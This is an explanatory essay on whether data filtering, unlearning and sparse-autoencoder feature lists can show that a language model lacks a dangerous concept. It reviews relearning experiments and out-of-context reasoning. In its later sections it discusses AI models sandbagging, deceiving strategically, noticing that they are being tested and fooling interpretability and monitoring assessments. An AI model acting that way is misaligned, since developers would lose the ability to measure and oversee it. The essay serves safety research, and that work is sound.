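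Even filtering training data by date can let later text through. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests its models on 2,344 historical events and treats a correct answer about anything after the cutoff as a sign that later text leaked into the training data. Descriptions of events began to get harder for the models to predict around the cutoff, and stayed harder to predict for later events.

The clearest measurements of how much models learn about withheld material from related data come from protein models, which are trained on amino acid sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) withheld viral proteins from some models' training data. They then tested how well filtered and unfiltered models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, ranked the effects of mutations.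 Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models and by 0.071 in filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones without training on any viral proteins, though the 95% interval is wide (13% to 60%). For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

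Filtering also harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions. Maiwald and colleagues take this as a sign that some kinds of prediction transfer better than others. This difference would make sense if stability depends mostly on rules common to all proteins.

### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models lacked the facts but did well when given the abstract, which means they had enough general features to represent the contents of an unfamiliar abstract.

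This is a fairly weak test of whether a model can assemble a concept. The questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so a model could answer many of them by matching phrases. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task, in which the model had to apply new meanings defined in the prompt. Open models often encoded these meanings in their activations but struggled to use them, and even the best closed reasoning models tested were unreliable.

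In practice, though, a task may only require the model to find and read a passage. Barez and colleagues point out that a filtered model with a search tool can acquire information that was left out of its training data.

### How quickly a filtered model catches up

If a filtered model has all the parts of a subject and lacks only their combinations, a little further training might restore its knowledge of the subject. Results vary widely, apparently because the studies measure different things.

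In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a large text collection and trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. They then trained each model further on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the full collection. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. That much text can contain only a small fraction of the medical facts in the removed text. Most of what the model regained must therefore have been the vocabulary, format and common patterns of medical writing, which dominate the average loss and which the model could largely build from features it already had.

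Specific facts came back much more slowly. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted further training on the withheld subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. This fits the biography experiments, where a model needed many exposures to each fact. The studies behind the 100,000 and 300 million token figures differ in subject, model size and measure, so the gap between them isn't a clean comparison of patterns with facts. But too few exposures to each fact would explain the gap well.

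Slow relearning is also an imperfect sign that something is missing. Glarou and Jaggi trained other models on the same filtered text, but every 50 steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. At the largest size, these models needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The added steps withheld no additional text, so the extra delay must have come from how they changed the weights.

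*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the same point about the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in an equivalent form left its outputs unchanged but made it slower to retrain than a filtered model. The paper also proves that, under complete filtering, the weights contain no information about the particular withheld sample. This guarantee is limited, because safe text and existing features can still support the same task.

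### Unlearning: deleted or hidden?

Unlearning trains a model further to suppress what it has learned about a subject. RMU, a common method, pushes the model's activations on the target text toward a random vector while training its activations on other text to stay close to their original values. Circuit breaking trains the activations on the target text to be perpendicular to the original ones.

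Immediately after they are applied, these methods can look as good as filtering or better. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target subject, the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores on the target facts didn't change. The articles did not contain the target facts, so the facts must still have been in the circuit-broken models' weights.

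Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested several unlearning methods, including RMU, on knowledge from the models' original training. When unlearning had left a model's other abilities largely intact, they could recover at least 88% of its earlier accuracy. They conclude that the methods hid most of the knowledge rather than removing it. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the methods it examines tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly.

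In Rathi and Radford's comparison, RMU at first made models far worse at medical text than filtering did. With further training, their loss dropped almost at once, and the largest RMU model caught up after 13 times fewer tokens than one trained with token filtering. A model's performance just after an intervention is therefore a poor guide to what is left in its weights.

Two studies from 2026 looked at activations after unlearning and reached different results. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of the altered models and found that much of the supposedly forgotten content was still readable, even in models that failed multiple-choice questions about it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) instead measured whether a model's activations show that it recognises a correct answer. Here are some of its scores, with the score for items that the model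 never knew as a baseline:

| Model | Recognition | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its knowledge without a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| After circuit breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B before RMU | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |

By this measure, circuit breaking hides knowledge and RMU erases it, yet further training quickly undid RMU. A plausible explanation is that RMU scrambles the activations used in the recognition test but leaves much of the stored knowledge in the weights. A decoder trained on the scrambled activations could then still read them, while a test for one particular signal would fail. This remains a guess, because nobody seems to have run all three tests on the same model.

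The recognition test also suggests that unlearning is not fully selective. When the researchers applied unlearning only to cybersecurity, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. A method that removed only components specific to cybersecurity should have left recognition in the other two subjects unchanged.

### Working out what the training text never states

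Filtering removes text that states a fact, but the remaining text may imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer such facts during training and use them later, without the clues in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

The best-known experiment in "Connecting the Dots" fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or compass direction between known cities and a place with a name such as "City 50337". Five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) were given names like this, and each had about 5,000 statements. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't copy the answer from a near neighbour. Three exact distances can fix a point on the globe, but each training example gave only one noisy distance or direction.

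When asked which city the name stood for, the model was right 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. It could also apply the answer to choosing a typical food, giving the right option a probability of 57% when the wrong ones came from neighbouring countries.

The other tasks had mixed results:

- **Functions.** From pairs of inputs and outputs for 19 arithmetic functions, the model could write definitions of most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, and compute inverses. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. A separate test included functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, and it did well on those. It was only slightly better than the baseline at chaining two functions together.
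- **Coins.** Each example showed the result of a coin flip. The probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave were enough to tell whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 of GPT-4. Their direct answers were not very accurate.
- **Unnamed functions.** When the training examples mixed two functions and gave neither a name, the model identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly overall.

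GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Prompting GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the training examples worked worse than fine-tuning on all of them, and failed completely on some tasks.

These results don't show a model forming a concept it lacked. GPT-3.5 already knew Paris well, and fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to it. The same is true of later experiments on behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) mentions models that learned to take the risky option in a series of choices and could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts another case, in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it were in the nineteenth century. "Risky" and "nineteenth century" are broad features that the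 models would already have had.

The function x + 883 is closer to a withheld idea, since the model may never have encountered that rule, but it simply combines addition and a number. The model did badly on the unnamed functions, which are probably the best analogy for a withheld idea because text that merely implies an idea is unlikely to give it a convenient name.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models' related ability to use facts from earlier training text to interpret examples in later training. A filtered model could in principle do the same with facts from earlier general science text.

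### Is hazardous expertise derivable or arbitrary?

A model can rebuild a withheld fact only if the remaining text narrows down the answer. If a filter removed every text about our Camden street but kept those about neighbouring streets, the model might work out which roads the street connects, but not the year one of its houses burned down. Even a model that was very good at inference would need another source, such as a search tool, to find the year.

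Withholding individual facts from training could test this directly, but only if models trained on the full text learn those facts. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on full and filtered versions of the same text. For 3,221 of the facts tested, the two entities appeared together at least ten times in the Wikipedia text. The full model was right and the filtered model wrong on only 261 of these. For the rest, either the full model hadn't learned the fact or the filtered model could pick the right option anyway.

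O'Brien and colleagues suspect that dangerous scientific knowledge is mostly of the arbitrary kind. They note that filtering seems to work poorly against tendencies such as toxic language, and suggest that this is because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic. Scientific and engineering facts are precise, and only a small part of the training text teaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

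Treutlein and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a model could infer a hazardous fact from descriptions of standard laboratory methods even after a developer has removed every statement of that fact from the training data. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this, because real cases would require much more complex inferences than the tasks in their experiments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text in practice.

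Expertise in any technical field probably combines facts that must be learned from a source, such as measured values and experimental results, with conclusions an expert can often work out, such as which principle applies or why a procedure failed. The test in *Deep Ignorance* asks mainly for facts, and O'Brien and colleagues say that it doesn't measure dangerous ability directly. A drop to chance-level scores on such a test may therefore overstate how much ability a model has lost, especially if the model reasons well and can look things up.

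The text models in these filtering experiments are also small by current standards. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in its prompt. O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

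## What a claim that a model lacks a dangerous concept can rest on

If filtering stops working as models improve, developers will want to check what knowledge a finished model contains. Questioning the model can miss facts that it stores but that don't appear in its answers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models could help "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". A developer could then say that a model has no concept of some little-known poison, which is a stronger claim than saying that the poison didn't appear in its answers.

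### The hope of listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues described an early version of this hope in 2022. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing can't provide this confidence, because a model might behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. With a list of all the model's features, researchers could make statements about every feature at once, and might also notice dangers they hadn't thought to look for. In a network without superposition, this list would be the list of neurons.

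Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, adds that machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar kinds of input, whereas safety depends on how a model behaves in the worst case on unfamiliar kinds. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over" that covers all of a model's behaviour in some sense, but calls this a "vague, highly speculative idea".

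To get from such a list to the conclusion that a model can't help anyone make the poison, we need four premises:

1. The list includes every feature of the model.
2. If the model represents the poison, the poison has its own entry.
3. The labels are accurate enough for someone to recognise that entry.
4. A model with no concept of the poison can't help anyone make it.

### Common enough to learn, too rare to list

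Suppose the poison is mentioned once per billion tokens in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, or about 10,000 times in total. That is ten times the 1,000 exposures per fact that were enough for models to store about 2 bits per parameter in the experiments with invented biographies. But the poison would probably be missing from the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. That dictionary had 12 million alive latents, so it would tend to include only concepts mentioned more than about 83 times per billion tokens, which is about 80 times as often as the poison.

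More generally, let T be the number of training tokens, E the number of exposures the model needs and N the number of alive latents. The model can learn concepts with a frequency above E/T, while the dictionary tends to include those above 1/N. The ratio of the two thresholds is

T / (E × N) = 10¹³ / (1,000 × 1.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 830

The dictionary would probably miss concepts with between 1,000 and 830,000 mentions in the training set. By Zipf's law, it would have latents for only about one in 830 of the concepts that appeared often enough for the model to learn. To cover them all, it would need T/E, or 10 billion, alive latents, and even more with more training data.

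These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **Useful mentions.** Unlike the invented biographies, real text might mention the poison 10,000 times but explain how to make it only 50 times, perhaps always in the same words.
- **Spare capacity.** At 27 parameters each, 10 billion concepts would take 270 billion parameters. A smaller model would have to leave many of them out.
- **The frequency rule.** It comes from one layer of one model released in 2024, and the dictionary could still include the poison by luck.
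- **Similar text.** The calculation assumes that the poison is as rare in the SAE's training text as in the model's, which would not be true of a specialised SAE.

The gap would remain even if the estimates were substantially wrong. If the model needed ten times as many exposures and the dictionary had ten times as many latents, the ratio would still be about 8.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers can find evidence for a hypothesis about a model, but can't prove that something is absent unless they know they haven't missed it. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

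To get around this, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Nanda replied that an SAE's reconstruction could still carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its latents, or through latents that don't quite mean what researchers think. Running the model on reconstructions might remove a dedicated component for the poison that the dictionary had missed, but if the model represented the poison as a combination of broad features, the latents for those features would keep it.

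### A complete list with no entry for the poison

Suppose the model represents the poison only as a combination of "plant extract", "toxic" and "nineteenth century". A complete and correctly labelled list of the model's features would have those three entries but none for the poison. A larger dictionary wouldn't help, because the model has no separate direction for the poison.

A very large dictionary might eventually learn a latent for the combination anyway, as the nine-latent dictionary did for coloured shapes. In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that a dictionary with no size limit could learn one latent for every piece of data, which would cover all the data without explaining it. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own unrelated name, and so has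 no number system.

Smith distinguishes a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which models represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version probably false. The listing argument depends on the strong version, and also on each direction having a single meaning that people can understand. The "dark matter" estimate of more than a billion missing features also depends on the strong version.

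Checking combinations of latents quickly becomes impractical as the combinations get larger. Twelve million latents form about 7 × 10¹³ pairs and 3 × 10²⁰ triples. At a billion checks per second, the pairs would take 20 hours and the triples about 9,000 years.

A probe can still combine the dictionary's three broad latents, but it would usually do better on the original activations because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues note, a reconstruction contains less information than the activation it approximates.

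Developers could also monitor the combination, for example with an alarm that goes off when all three latents are active. If each latent responds to 90% of relevant passages, and their misses are independent, the alarm catches 0.9³ ≈ 73% of them. It would also go off for other poisons that fit the description, and for passages that mention a harmless plant extract and an unrelated toxin. That may be acceptable for monitoring. But developers have to know which combination to monitor, so the alarm can't support a claim that the list contains nothing dangerous.

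Failing to find a latent can support the narrower claim that a model lacks a dedicated direction for a common concept. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the model has such a direction, and that the dictionary finds 95% of directions for concepts this common and produces a false match 1% of the time when there is no direction. If we find no latent, the probability of a direction falls from 50% to about 5%. For a rare concept, the dictionary might find only 2% of directions, and finding no latent would then lower the probability only from 50% to 49.7%.

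Models rarely lack common concepts, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous concept would be most useful when a developer has filtered a subject out of the training data. Researchers could train one SAE on a filtered model and another on an unfiltered one, using text in which the subject's main concepts are common. If only the unfiltered model's dictionary had latents for those concepts, this would be good evidence that the filtered model has no dedicated directions for them, although it could still represent them as combinations of broader features.

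### Reading the labels

Even with a complete list, someone must recognise the dangerous entry. If 99.9% of the labels for 12 million latents were right, 12,000 would still be wrong. People can't carefully read the examples for millions of latents, so AI systems would have to write and check most of the labels. Olah worries about relying on one AI system to audit another, because researchers would have to trust the auditor.

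Olah also suggests a way to make a long list manageable. Features may form families, such as features for each word in each language, and researchers might be able to understand a family without reading every member. This could work well for words and languages but seems less promising for poisons, because a harmless compound and a dangerous one could belong to the same family, and the audit needs to tell them apart.

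Labels usually come from the text that activates a latent, and Smith argues that this can miss what the latent does. A program may use a variable to count how many times it has repeated a step, even though the count doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A model could have features like this. Smith also found latents in small Pythia models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task. The text that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, so a label based on that text would miss their role in the task.

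### Knowing about a poison and being able to make it

Finding a latent for something dangerous doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included latents for deception and for dangerous content such as making biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model that refuses to help make a poison also needs some way to recognise the request.

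Elhage and colleagues qualify their own proposal in a similar way. They expect any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour, so "there is no deceptive behaviour feature" isn't quite the claim they want. They suggest claiming instead that features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. To support that claim, researchers would have to understand how the model uses its features as well as list them.

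It can also be wrong to infer that a model lacks an ability because it lacks a concept. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knows something without any part of it representing that knowledge. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations, and nothing in the program apart from the search as a whole need represent the reason. Similarly, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal.

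This objection is stronger for deception and planning than for chemistry. A model might mislead people through many small habits, none of which is a feature for deception, but no set of habits will give it a chemical's measured boiling point. In chemistry, the more likely exception is a model that has no concept of the poison but gets a description of it from a prompt or a search tool, as a filtered model can.

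### Discovery instead of proof

Smith thinks SAEs can still be useful, depending on whether researchers want "existence proofs or exhaustive guarantees". If researchers find a latent for a worrying concept, they can test it, for example by switching it off. This works even if the dictionary is incomplete and some of the model's concepts are combinations of broader features. But a guarantee that the model lacks a dangerous concept fails if the dictionary is missing that concept or the model represents it as a combination.

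In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith now thinks one objection was probably always fatal to the version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a simple meaning. The objection is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Smith describes the strong hypothesis as once very influential but now much less so, and values SAEs more as an approximate tool for exploring and debugging models than as a way to find their true variables.

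Peng, Movva and colleagues favour SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, and likewise suggest using them for auditing and safety. They don't propose using an SAE's dictionary to prove that a model lacks a concept. An audit that finds one real problem has succeeded, even if the dictionary misses many others.

Nanda reaches a similar conclusion about interpretability in general. Nanda once believed it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning ones with roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, but now doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing can reach this standard for systems much more intelligent than people. Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods that fail in different ways. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda said that interpretability could not guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that nothing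 else could either. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team has since moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical goals.

Nanda allows that listing could become more realistic if large numbers of highly capable AI researchers could inspect every latent in detail. This would help with wrong labels and perhaps with checking how the model uses each latent. It wouldn't add concepts the dictionary missed, though such researchers might also invent better methods.

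### What developers claimed in 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show how developers word such findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model offered with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability, or of long-term strategic deception. It also acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments. Anthropic is therefore reporting what its search found, without claiming that the model is incapable of deception.

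For part of this assessment, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a plain-language description. A Claude-based investigator used it to look for places where the model's internal state differed from its output. In some cases the output included fabricated information that the activations apparently represented as made up. In others, the activations seemed to represent the situation as a test, but the output didn't mention this. Anthropic did not consider any of these findings a sign of significant misalignment.

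This method doesn't depend on a fixed dictionary, so it could in principle describe a combination of features that has no latent. But it can only describe the activations it is given, which here came from an early version of the model, mostly while it processed transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A poison that none of the transcripts led the model to represent would not appear in the descriptions.

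Anthropic used an SAE in its work on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model from 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the SAE covered one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and its latents had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These broad concepts probably appear often in the training text, so an SAE is much more likely to have latents for them than for a particular poison.

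In the September card, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic bases this judgement on tests of what the model can do, including trials with people and automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences. Since it believes that the model has some dangerous ability, it relies on safeguards that block certain requests and doesn't need to claim that the model lacks the relevant concepts.

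### Eight claims of absence

The claim that a model "doesn't have" a dangerous concept could mean several things. The following table lists these meanings, starting with the one least informative about the risk.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| We found no latent for the concept. | A search through the labels of one dictionary |
| The dictionary would probably have had a latent if the model had a direction. | Latents for most comparable concepts that are equally rare |
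| The model has no dedicated direction for the concept. | Specialised SAEs and probes at several layers, with removal and remainder tests on any candidates |
| The activations don't identify the concept, even as a combination. | Probes on descriptions that don't name it, with similar and invented concepts as controls |
| The model can't state or use the dangerous facts. | Failure to complete the original passages, choose from a list or answer after reasoning, plus checks for sandbagging |
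| The weights don't contain the facts. | Records showing that the training text left them out, and no recovery after further training on unrelated text |
| The model can't work out the facts or look them up. | Tests with related knowledge, plenty of time to reason and the tools that users will have |
| Nobody can teach the model the facts cheaply. | Attempts by skilled people to retrain it on the subject, with a stated budget |

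Each claim needs its own evidence, because the later claims don't always imply the earlier ones. For example, the unfiltered model with rewritten weights was slow to retrain but had lost no knowledge. A model could also have a clear direction for the poison's name but no information about how to make the poison.

Interpretability can contribute most to the first four claims, and can help check the fifth by looking for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output. From the fifth claim on, most of the evidence comes from training data and from attempts to get the model to do something. Failed attempts can support an upper limit on the success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That limit may not hold for an attacker who uses a better method.

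The final claim has to include a limit on how much the model is taught afterward, such as the 300 million tokens of further training in *Deep Ignorance*, because almost any capable model can learn a poison's name from one sentence in a prompt. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can try to exceed that limit. If the developer keeps the weights private and controls any further training, it matters more whether the model can work out the missing facts or find them with a search tool.
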